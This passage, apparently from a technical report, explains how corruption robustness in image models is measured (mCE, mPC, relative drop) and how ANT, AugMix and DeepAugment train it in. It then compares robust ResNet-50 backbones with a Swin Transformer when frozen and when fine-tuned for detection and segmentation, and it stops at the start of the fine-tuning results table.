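# Data augmentation, architecture and the survival of corruption robustness under full fine-tuning

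## The question, and how robustness to image corruptions is measured

Corruption robustness is how well a computer vision model keeps its performance when noise, blur, bad weather or compression degrades its input images. Researchers have mostly measured it on image classifiers, which are networks that give one label to a whole picture, and mostly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in a thousand categories. But many people use an ImageNet classifier only as the starting point for another model.

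Suppose a team is building a detector that draws a box around each pedestrian or bicycle in a vehicle camera's images and labels it. The team has too few annotated street photographs to train a network from scratch, so it downloads an ImageNet classifier that was trained on deliberately altered images to make it tolerate noise and snow. It then trains this network further on its own photographs, nearly all taken on clear days, until the detector works well. The question is whether the detector is still more robust than one built from an ordinary classifier, given that nothing in the second round of training penalised the network for failing in snow.

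Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, tried something similar and found that the robustness gains from the first round shrank after the second. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, asked the question more generally and included in the comparison a network of a different design with no special robustness training.

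### From classifier to detector

The first round of training, here on ImageNet, is called pretraining, and the second, on the task the team cares about, is called fine-tuning. Between the two, the team keeps the classifier's backbone, the stack of layers that turns pixels into features (grids of numbers that record which visual patterns occur where). It replaces the final layer, which turned those features into ImageNet labels, with a head, a set of new layers for the new task.

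MMDetection's *Tutorial 1*, from the documentation of a software toolbox for detection, illustrates this with Mask R-CNN, a common detector. Only the backbone, a four-stage convolutional network called ResNet-50, loads ImageNet weights. A "neck" combines the outputs of the four stages into a pyramid of feature maps at several scales. One head proposes regions that may contain an object, and others classify each region, adjust its box and trace the object's outline. The neck is newly initialized, like the heads, so for questions of transfer it counts as part of the head.

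The team can now train in two ways. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, give the standard definitions. In fixed-feature transfer the backbone serves as a feature extractor: its weights stay frozen and only the head trains. In full-network transfer, or full fine-tuning, the pretrained weights are merely the initial values, and gradient descent updates all of them. Write $\theta$ for the backbone's weights, $\phi$ for the head's weights, $L$ for the error on the new task and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A plain gradient step in full fine-tuning is

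$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi).$$

Fixed-feature transfer omits the first of these updates.

A gradient step changes a network's parameters but not its graph of operations, meaning which computations it performs and which output feeds which input. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 still slides small filters across the image, although the values in the filters have changed. A Swin Transformer, the other architecture in Yamada and Otani's comparison, still divides the image into patches and mixes information among the patches in each local window by attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the patches' content.

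Full fine-tuning usually gives a better model than freezing the backbone to protect its robustness. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, an ordinary ImageNet network reached 38.5% accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types with its features fixed and 86.2% when every weight could change. Full fine-tuning was also more accurate on nearly all of their other datasets, though the gap was smaller on most of them.

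Very large backbones have lately weakened this argument. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a detector with about 100 million trainable parameters on top of a frozen backbone of seven billion. It matched the best detectors of its time, and the paper claims it was the first competitive detector with a frozen backbone. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) used a smaller convolutional backbone distilled from DINOv3, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger network. When frozen, this backbone was worse at locating objects than one with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, but it was better when fully fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning remains the case that matters for backbones the size of a ResNet-50.

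Full fine-tuning can leave a few weights unchanged in practice. The Mask R-CNN configuration that MMDetection documents freezes the first of the backbone's four stages and the running statistics that the batch-normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs. Yamada and Otani trained their ResNet-50 detectors with MMDetection's default configuration, changing only the learning rate and the initial weights. Some early backbone weights therefore probably stayed fixed in their "full-network" detection runs. If so, those runs were a somewhat easier test of whether the ResNets' learned robustness survives than "full-network" implies.

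### The fifteen corruptions

Comparing a classifier with a detector built from it requires image degradations that apply to both. The usual set comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which presents fifteen algorithms for degrading an image, sorted into four groups. Each algorithm has five levels of severity, from barely visible to nearly destructive.

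| Group | Corruption | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | low light |
| | shot | the graininess of light itself |
| | impulse | bit errors |
| Blur | defocus | a lens out of focus |
| | glass | a frosted window |
| | motion | a fast-moving camera |
| | zoom | a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | snow | falling snow |
| | frost | ice crystals on the lens |
| | fog | fog, with a new pattern for each image |
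| | brightness | changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast | poor or harsh lighting |
| | elastic | local stretching of the image |
| | pixelation | enlargement of a low-resolution image |
| | JPEG | lossy compression |

ImageNet-C applies these 75 combinations of type and severity to the ImageNet validation images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted the same algorithms to images of any size and created COCO-C by applying them to COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects.

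Both benchmarks have a rule against training on the test corruptions. If a network is trained on Gaussian noise, its good performance on Gaussian noise is little evidence of how it will perform under conditions its developers did not foresee. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training with other distortions, and the robustness training in this report relies on this. They also supply four additional corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a method before the final test.

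The fifteen corruption algorithms partly stand in for real weather. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on clear street scenes and tested it on versions with carefully simulated fog. In the thickest fog, its score fell from 36.4 to 18.7. Adding artistically restyled copies of the training images improved performance on the synthetic corruptions and also raised the score in the thickest fog to 26.2. The test on real rain was weaker evidence. A detector trained on clear-weather driving footage lost almost nothing on images labelled "rainy", but many of those images showed little more than a wet road.

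Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that image collections scraped from the web contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on them has already been exposed to most of the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C. They measured the distance between the web collection LAION and each benchmark in the feature space of a separate network, and got about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for a new set of deliberately artificial distortions. Scores on ImageNet-C have also started to cluster near the top. This is a good reason to distrust ImageNet-C as a test of today's web-scale models, but it has much less force for networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, like those in the central comparison here.

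### Turning corrupted images into a score

For classifiers the usual score is mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the same images:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

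Researchers conventionally report the result as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so on average it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet under corruption.

Detectors need a different measure of performance, since a detector can miss an object, misname it or put the box in the wrong place. COCO uses average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. It rewards a detector for finding the objects without false alarms, and it averages over several standards of how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one. With $P_{c,s}$ for the AP on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, Michaelis and colleagues define mean performance under corruption and relative performance under corruption:

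$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The relative drop is what remains:

$$D = 1 - \mathrm{rPC}.$$

Lower is more robust. The same formulas work for any task where a higher $P$ is better, including classification accuracy.

Their baseline, a Faster R-CNN detector with an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone, scores 36.3 AP on clean COCO images and 18.2 on COCO-C. This gives $\mathrm{rPC} = 18.2/36.3 \approx 0.50$, a relative drop of about 50%.

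The relative drop varies by dataset, so the 50% from COCO-C is not a benchmark for every other figure. The same type of detector had a relative drop of about 40% on PASCAL VOC, a simpler dataset with a more lenient scoring rule, and about 67% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects. Yamada and Otani also use the relative drop as their main measure, but their formula for mPC averages only over the fifteen corruption types, and they do not state which severities they used. Their drops can therefore be used to compare their own models on one task, but should not be compared with the 50% from COCO-C.

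### When a smaller drop is the worse result

Relative drop measures the share of its clean performance that a model loses on corrupted images, but it doesn't show which model would work better in a car. For example, a hypothetical detector that scores 50 AP on clean images and 30 on corrupted ones has a relative drop of 40%, while one that scores 30 and 21 has a drop of 30%. The second is more robust by relative drop, but the first performs better on both corrupted and clean images.

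This also happens with real detectors. When Michaelis and colleagues replaced every COCO training image with a restyled version, corrupted performance fell from 18.2 to 14.1 AP, but the relative drop improved from about 50% to about 34% because clean performance fell even more, from 36.3 to 21.5 AP. For this reason, they rank models by mPC and treat rPC as supplementary.

The ratio can mislead in a subtler way that matters more for comparing architectures. Michaelis and colleagues tested four backbones of increasing capacity in the same detector. Clean scores rose from 36.3 to 41.3 AP and corrupted scores from 18.2 to 23.4. All four backbones lost about 18 points, yet the relative drop improved from 50% to 43% because the same loss was divided by a higher clean score. A smaller relative drop therefore does not by itself show that a network resists corruption better, although the larger backbones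 could be called more robust in that they detect more under corruption. The relative drop should always be read alongside the clean score.

Classification has the same problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds to a classifier's errors on clean images, again as a percentage of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scores 105, so the newer network loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does, even though it makes far fewer mistakes on corrupted images.

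For the question of transfer, the useful quantity is a difference between two relative drops on the same task. Call the ordinary ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 "Regular". The remaining advantage of another backbone $b$ is

$$A_b = D_{\text{Regular}} - D_b,$$

measured after transfer. If Regular's detector drops by 50% and a robust backbone's detector by 40%, the remaining advantage is 10 percentage points. At zero, the robustness training has bought nothing that survives in relative terms.

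### The hypothesis

A network can gain robustness from data augmentation or from its architecture. Data augmentation means training on altered images, as in DeepAugment, AugMix and ANT. Without any such training, Vision Transformers had done better on ImageNet-C than ordinary convolutional networks, which suggested that architecture also contributes. Yamada and Otani expected full fine-tuning to affect the two kinds of robustness differently. Robustness from augmentation is stored in the weights, so gradient updates on a new task can erase it. They attributed robustness from architecture to the network's topology, which those updates do not change.

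This is really two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The first is that fine-tuning overwrites learned robustness. If so, an augmented backbone should show a clear remaining advantage while frozen and a much smaller one after full fine-tuning, and the advantage should shrink more the further the weights move. An advantage of the same size in both settings would count against the claim. So would an advantage already missing in the frozen setting, because the backbone weights have not changed there and the cause must be something else, perhaps that the robustness is too specific to ImageNet to help with the new task. A partial loss would support only a weaker version, in which fine-tuning erodes robustness without erasing it. The advantage could also shrink because Regular became more robust during fine-tuning while the augmented backbone lost nothing. Distinguishing this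 from a loss of robustness requires each model's own scores as well as the difference between them.

The second claim is that robustness due to architecture persists. It predicts that a Swin Transformer keeps its advantage over Regular after full fine-tuning on more than one task. Even if it does, this is weaker support than it seems, because what a network computes depends on its weights as well as its architecture. The Swin Transformer in the comparison was pretrained on ImageNet, and its robustness might come from those pretrained weights and merely be harder to remove by fine-tuning. A sharper test would train both designs on the new task from random weights. If the Swin Transformer's advantage disappeared while clean performance was about equal, the original advantage would be due to pretraining. The claim would also be weakened if changing the training recipe, with the architecture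 fixed, affected robustness as much as changing the architecture does.

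## How DeepAugment, AugMix and ANT train robustness into a network

Whether robustness survives fine-tuning depends partly on how the network learned it. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned two robust versions of ResNet-50. One was trained with Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), which adds noise to the training images. The other, DeepAug+, was trained with both AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through damaged neural networks.

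### ANT: noise from a second network

The simplest way to make a classifier tolerate noise is to add noise to its training images. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) began with this method in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took an ordinary ResNet-50 and continued its training with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch (the images used for one gradient step). With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Part of that rise was to be expected, since Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions, but accuracy on the twelve corruptions outside the noise group also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Several earlier studies had found little or no such benefit, which turned out to depend heavily on the strength of the noise.

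Gaussian noise is not the most harmful noise of a given size. ANT adds a small second network, the noise generator, which learns what kind of noise hurts the classifier most. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the classifier $f$, $\psi$ for the weights of the generator $g$, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label and $L$ for the classification loss. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \delta\propto g_\psi(z),\quad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon.$$

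Here $z$ is an array of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each pixel value. The generator turns $z$ into a noise pattern $\delta$ to add to the image, and "clip" keeps the resulting pixel values between 0 and 1. The maximisation adjusts the generator so that its noise raises the classifier's loss, and the minimisation adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss.

The constraint $\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$ fixes the total amount of noise, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, so the generator can change only the kind of noise. Without it, the generator could raise the loss by increasing the noise until nothing of the picture remained. Rusak and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 135, about the size of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

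The generator has four layers and only 983 parameters. In the basic version, ANT1x1, every layer handles one pixel at a time, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours. In a variant, ANT3x3, one layer covers patches of three by three pixels, which allows small specks and blotches. The generator never receives the image, so it can only learn noise that does harm on average, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes a separate worst-case perturbation for each image. Even so, the median size of ANT noise needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify an image was 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

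Training alternates between updating the generator and updating the classifier. A classifier that adapts to the newest noise may lose its tolerance of older kinds, so Rusak and colleagues save the generator at regular intervals and reuse the copies. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator and 20% gets noise from earlier ones. Three times per epoch (one pass through the training set), they also replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier, so that the search does not get stuck on one kind of noise.

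Without this replay, accuracy on ImageNet-C falls from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below what training with plain Gaussian noise achieves. Rusak and colleagues also trained a classifier on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions, and it did almost as well as full ANT, so the variety of the noise seems to matter more than training the two networks against each other.

ANT1x1 raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 51.1%, and ANT3x3 raised it to 50.4%. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 77, while the two ANT networks had 62 and 63. Most of this improvement was on the noise corruptions, where ANT1x1 cut the average corruption error from about 82 to 39. Blur and digital corruptions improved by 8 to 10 points. Weather improved by only about 4, and performance on fog became slightly worse.

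The overall score overstates the robustness of a method that trains on noise, as Rusak and colleagues acknowledge for ANT1x1. Without the noise group, its accuracy is 47.7%, only 0.6 points above training with plain Gaussian noise. They argue that ANT3x3 avoids this problem because its specks differ enough from the test noises. But ANT3x3 reaches 64% to 65% on the three noise corruptions, nearly the same as ANT1x1, so the same caution probably applies to it. The specks seem to help with snow, where accuracy was 33% for the ordinary network, 36% for ANT1x1 and 39% for ANT3x3.

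ANT also starts from a pretrained network. Rusak and colleagues took the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of models, and trained it for 80 epochs. They started with a learning rate of 0.001, where the original training had ended. Gaussian noise training from random weights gave worse results.

ANT is itself a form of fine-tuning. Small gradient steps made an ordinary network much more robust to noise while its clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. Further small steps on clean images alone could plausibly remove that robustness, but this result doesn't prove it, because robustness may be harder to remove than to add.

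### AugMix: blending short chains of operations

ANT trains a network on noise and helps mainly with noise. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this kind of specialisation. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one distortion tends to memorise it, so training on one type of blur may not help with another. AugMix varies its alterations so much that the network has little chance to memorise any of them.

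AugMix combines simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it sideways or posterising it, which means reducing the number of colour levels. Hendrycks and colleagues left out changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because these overlap with ImageNet-C, and they used no noise or blur. Some overlap remains, because a posterised image looks much like one with heavy JPEG compression, which is an ImageNet-C corruption, as Rusak and colleagues point out.

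Applying many operations in a row quickly makes an image unrecognisable. AugMix runs a few short chains in parallel instead, then averages the results and blends the average with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

The default is $k=3$ chains, each with one to three operations of random strength. The weights $w_i$ come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that sum to one. The blending weight $m$ comes from a Beta distribution, which by default makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

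Suppose the first chain rotates a photograph of a bicycle slightly, the second posterises it and shifts it to the left, and the third rotates, posterises and shifts it. Suppose also that the random weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that $m$ is 0.4. A pixel with brightness 200 in the original might have the values 180, 100 and 60 after the three chains. Their weighted average is 132, and the final pixel is $0.4\times 200+0.6\times 132\approx 159$. The whole image looks like several faint, overlapping bicycles, but it is still recognisable as a bicycle.

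AugMix does this twice for each training image, with new random choices each time. The classifier then processes the original and both blends and gives three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The training loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. With $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$ as their average,

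$$\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{M_j}.$$

Suppose there are only two classes, bicycle and motorbike, and the classifier gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.8 for the original photograph, 0.6 for the first blend and 0.4 for the second. The average probability is 0.6. The three KL terms are about 0.092, 0 and 0.081, so the divergence, which is their mean, is about 0.058. It would be zero if all three predictions were the same, and for three distributions it can never exceed $\ln 3\approx 1.1$, which limits how much one badly distorted blend can add to the loss.

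The label $y$ appears only in the first term, which trains the classifier to label the clean image. The second term pulls the predictions for the clean image and the blends together, so the loss rewards labelling a blend correctly only indirectly.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effects of these ingredients separately on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted set of very small photographs in ten classes. Standard training gave an error rate of 26.9%. The variety from random chains of operations accounted for the largest part of the full method's gain, reducing the error rate to 17.0% on its own. Adding the consistency term to the chains lowered it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%.

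The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 trained from random weights for 180 epochs. AugMix lowered its mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The gains were more even than ANT's. The noise, blur and digital groups each improved by 13 or 14 points on average, and weather by about 9. The largest individual gains were on contrast (79 to 58) and motion blur (84 to 66), although AugMix includes no contrast or blur operation. Blending may be responsible, since averaging slightly displaced copies of an image smears edges and weakens contrast.

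### DeepAugment: distortions from damaged networks

AugMix uses a short, hand-written list of operations. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) turned to neural networks for more varied distortions. Their method, DeepAugment, uses two existing image-to-image networks. EDSR is a super-resolution network, which enlarges pictures and fills in detail. CAE is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and reconstructs it. When undamaged, each network returns an image close to its input.

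DeepAugment passes training images through image-to-image networks that it damages on purpose. It sets some of the weights to zero, reverses their signs, or flips and transposes the filters. As each image passes through, DeepAugment also alters the activations, the numbers that one layer hands to the next, for example by reversing the signs of a random selection of them. In the published pseudocode, the damage to the weights has a 5% chance of being redrawn at each image, so one damaged network handles about twenty images on average. The damage to the activations changes with every image. The resulting images have odd colours and textures, but the objects usually keep their shape and place, so the original label still fits.

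Before the classifier's training begins, each of the two networks produces a distorted copy of the whole ImageNet training set. The classifier then trains on the clean set and both copies together. Unlike ANT's generator, the damaged networks never adapt to the classifier's weaknesses.

The choice of image network does not seem critical. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried DeepAugment with untrained, randomly weighted networks and tested the resulting classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 63.9%. DeepAugment reduced it to 57.8% with EDSR and CAE, and to 57.6% with the untrained networks. At least on this test, the classifier gained nothing from EDSR and CAE having been trained on images.

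On ImageNet-C, DeepAugment lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 60.4. The noise group again improved most, with its average corruption error falling from about 82 to 49, even though DeepAugment adds no explicit noise. The other three groups improved by 11 to 15 points. The mCE was 64.0 with EDSR alone and 67.0 with CAE alone, so the two kinds of distortion complement each other.

This ablation suggests that DeepAugment may also produce training images that resemble a test corruption. EDSR alone cut the error on pixelation from 77 to 46, whereas CAE alone cut it only to 63. EDSR was built to enlarge low-resolution images, and ImageNet-C creates pixelation by enlarging such images, so EDSR's damaged outputs may well resemble pixelated pictures.

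The baseline mCE here is 76.7, but it was 80.6 in the AugMix experiments, with the same clean error of 23.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a ResNet-50 from a different codebase scored 80.6. Implementation details can apparently shift mCE by about four points without changing clean accuracy, so each method should be compared with its own baseline.

### Why DeepAug+ combines two methods

Hendrycks and colleagues also evaluated AugMix against the 76.7 baseline, and Rusak and colleagues report the same corruption errors for their ordinary ResNet-50, so the methods can all be compared directly. The group columns below are averages of the rounded corruption errors in the two papers, and lower is better throughout.

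| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean error (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| ANT1x1 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 72.3 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 62 |
| ANT3x3 | 23.9 | 39.3 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 63 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

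DeepAugment is much better than AugMix on noise and somewhat better on weather, while AugMix is better on motion blur (59 against 65) and zoom blur (64 against 76). Combining them lowers the errors on these two blurs to 50 and 61. DeepAugment alone improves mCE by 16.3 points and AugMix alone by 11.4. Together they improve it by 23.1, so the combination keeps most of each gain. Clean error with both is 24.2%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

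Going by the table, a detector that inherits ANT's robustness should benefit mostly on noisy images, while one that inherits DeepAug+'s robustness should benefit in all four groups.

For comparison, the much deeper ResNet-152 has an mCE of 69.3 with ordinary training. Augmentation can also compete with very large datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues compared two versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network. The version pretrained on about a billion Instagram images scored 51.7, while the version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, without those images, scored 44.5.

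Part of the gain carries over to real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry pictures from Flickr. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on them from 58.7% to 51.7%, while the average error on simulated blurs fell from 65% to 45%. The improvement on real blurs was therefore about a third as large as on simulated ones.

These augmentations help even less with other changes in the images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of shop from North American street images and tested them on shopfronts in France. The error was 56.7% with ordinary training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. They attribute this to the augmentations mainly reducing a network's dependence on texture, which does little to help it with an unfamiliar style of building.

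### The same operations with different numbers

ANT's generator, AugMix's chains and DeepAugment's damaged networks only supply training images and are absent when the classifier is in use. The trained classifier is a ResNet-50 with the same layers in the same order as an ordinary one. The two differ only in their weights and the running statistics of their batch-normalisation layers. Copying these values from the ordinary network into the robust one would make it identical to the ordinary network, with the same mCE of 76.7.

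The whole gain, up to 23 points of mCE, is therefore stored in values that full fine-tuning can change, as Yamada and Otani assumed. How much of the gain is lost depends on the new task and on how training proceeds.

All three methods also keep clean images in training. AugMix computes its label loss on the clean image, DeepAugment includes the original training set, and ANT leaves half of each batch untouched. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) suggests that this matters. It compares five augmentation methods, including AugMix and DeepAugment, on corruption benchmarks and other tests. Every method that produced at least some images close to the originals improved overall robustness compared with ordinary training, while a style-changing method that produced no such images brought no gain. Similarly, in the detector experiment by Michaelis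 and colleagues, replacing every training image with a restyled copy lowered performance on corrupted images.

### Augmentation in 2025 and 2026

Training on altered images is still one of the main ways to make a network robust to corruption, and leading methods still use AugMix. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports that NoisyMix was the top method for corrupted CIFAR images on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noise and with mixtures of different images.

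Siedel and colleagues added a million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and gave some of them the textures and colours of paintings. They reasoned that synthetic images have good shapes but flawed textures, so replacing the textures should do no harm. The restyled images scored worse on the usual measure of realism, but on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR, the classifier did best when 40% to 50% of the synthetic images had been restyled.

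Together with simple image operations, this gave 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. The best AugMix networks of 2019 had reached about 89% and 65%, though with different architectures. All of these tests use small images, so they are weak evidence of how a robust ImageNet backbone would perform.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports newer ImageNet-C figures and introduces a method that changes the network's filters instead of the images. Between epochs, the method identifies the filters whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted, and replaces some of the others with flipped or rearranged copies of these stable filters. This lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered clean accuracy by about one point. It lowered the mCE of a network trained with AugMix from 72.8 to 68.1. Like the older methods, it leaves the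 operations of the finished network unchanged.

The AugMix figure of 72.8 is surprisingly weak. It improves on the ordinary ResNet-50 by about 4 points, while Hendrycks and colleagues found an 11-point improvement over the same baseline in 2020. Differences in training set-up may explain the gap, and they are a reason to be careful with the score of any single robust checkpoint.

Yang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, which uses stronger augmentation and better optimisation. It reached an mCE of 66.5, ten points better than the same architecture with ordinary training. ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger convolutional network, reached 53.6 with a modern recipe. This equals the 2020 score of the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. On clean images, ConvNeXt-base misclassifies 16% and that ResNet-50 misclassifies 24%. The ResNet-50 therefore has the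 smaller relative drop, although it is no better on corrupted images.

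## Object detection and segmentation: robust ResNet-50s against a Swin Transformer

Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the three ResNet-50s (Regular, ANT and DeepAug+) and Swin-T, the smallest Swin Transformer, for object detection and segmentation, which require a model to locate what is in an image as well as name it. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and Swin-T about 28 million, so size alone is unlikely to explain a difference in robustness between them.

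### The two tasks

A Swin Transformer produces feature maps at several resolutions, as a ResNet-50 does, so the same detection and segmentation heads work with both. The original Vision Transformer would have been a poor choice for these tasks because it produces a single coarse feature map, which is enough to label an image but not to outline the objects in it.

For object detection, Yamada and Otani combined each backbone with Mask R-CNN and trained on COCO. For semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, they used a UperNet head and the ADE20K dataset (20,210 training images, 2,000 validation images and 150 classes).

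The score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mean IoU. Suppose 800 pixels belong to a bed, and the model labels 700 pixels as bed, 600 of them correctly. The intersection is 600 pixels. The union is the 900 pixels that are bed in the true labels, the model's labels or both, so the IoU for beds is 600/900, or about 0.67. Mean IoU averages this over all classes.

Yamada and Otani tested each backbone with both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. In the main experiments, they did not use the robustness methods during fine-tuning. They then applied the fifteen corruptions to the validation images and computed the relative drop.

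They tested AugMix only as part of DeepAug+, so the results can't show whether its robustness survives better than DeepAugment's.

### With the backbone frozen

The frozen runs show whether robustness learned on ImageNet is useful for the new task at all. Yamada and Otani report the drops by corruption group. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Task | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All fifteen |
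|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Regular | 36.1 | 44.0 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 29.3 |
| | ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 16.2 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
| | DeepAug+ | 16.4 | 29.3 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| | Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 10.1 | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| ADE20K | Regular | 49.0 | 29.4 | 25.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
| | ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 13.0 | 20.1 |
| | DeepAug+ | 20.1 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| | Swin-T | 13.6 | 23.5 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 17.2 |

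The numbers must be percentages of the clean score. Regular's 44.0 for blur on COCO cannot be a loss in AP points, because Michaelis and colleagues found that an ordinary Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 scores only 37.3 AP on clean images.

The noise group has three corruptions and the other groups have four each, so the drop over all fifteen is

$$D=\frac{3D_{\text{noise}}+4D_{\text{blur}}+4D_{\text{weather}}+4D_{\text{digital}}}{15}.$$

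For Regular on COCO this gives $(3\times36.09+4\times44.00+4\times17.59+4\times21.17)/15\approx29.3$. The formula is exact if each group figure is a plain average, because all fifteen corrupted scores are divided by the same clean score.

Both robust ResNets kept a clear advantage over Regular, and the pattern across corruption groups matches how each was trained. ANT helped mainly with noise, cutting the drop on ADE20K from 49.0% to 17.8%, but made almost no difference to weather on that task. DeepAug+ improved on Regular in every group on both tasks, with an overall advantage of about 11 points on each, compared with 8.2 points in relative drop on ImageNet-C. Different tasks have different scales, so the larger figure doesn't mean that the robustness grew, but some of it evidently remained useful with a new head on tasks other than ImageNet classification.

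Swin-T also did well, which surprised Yamada and Otani. It had the smallest drop under weather corruptions in both tasks and under noise on ADE20K. Noise makes up a fifth of the corruptions but accounts for about 60% of Swin-T's overall advantage over Regular on ADE20K. On that dataset's digital corruptions, Swin-T was barely better than Regular and worse than both robust ResNets.

Over all fifteen corruptions, DeepAug+ was about three points better than Swin-T on COCO and nearly equal to it on ADE20K. From these results alone, augmentation looks at least as good a source of transferable robustness as the Swin architecture.

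### After full fine-tuning

Yamada and Otani then repeated both tasks with full fine-tuning, which changed the order. The table lists the relative drops in percent and, for reference, the drops on ImageNet-C before any transfer.

| | Regular | ANT | DeepAug+ | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
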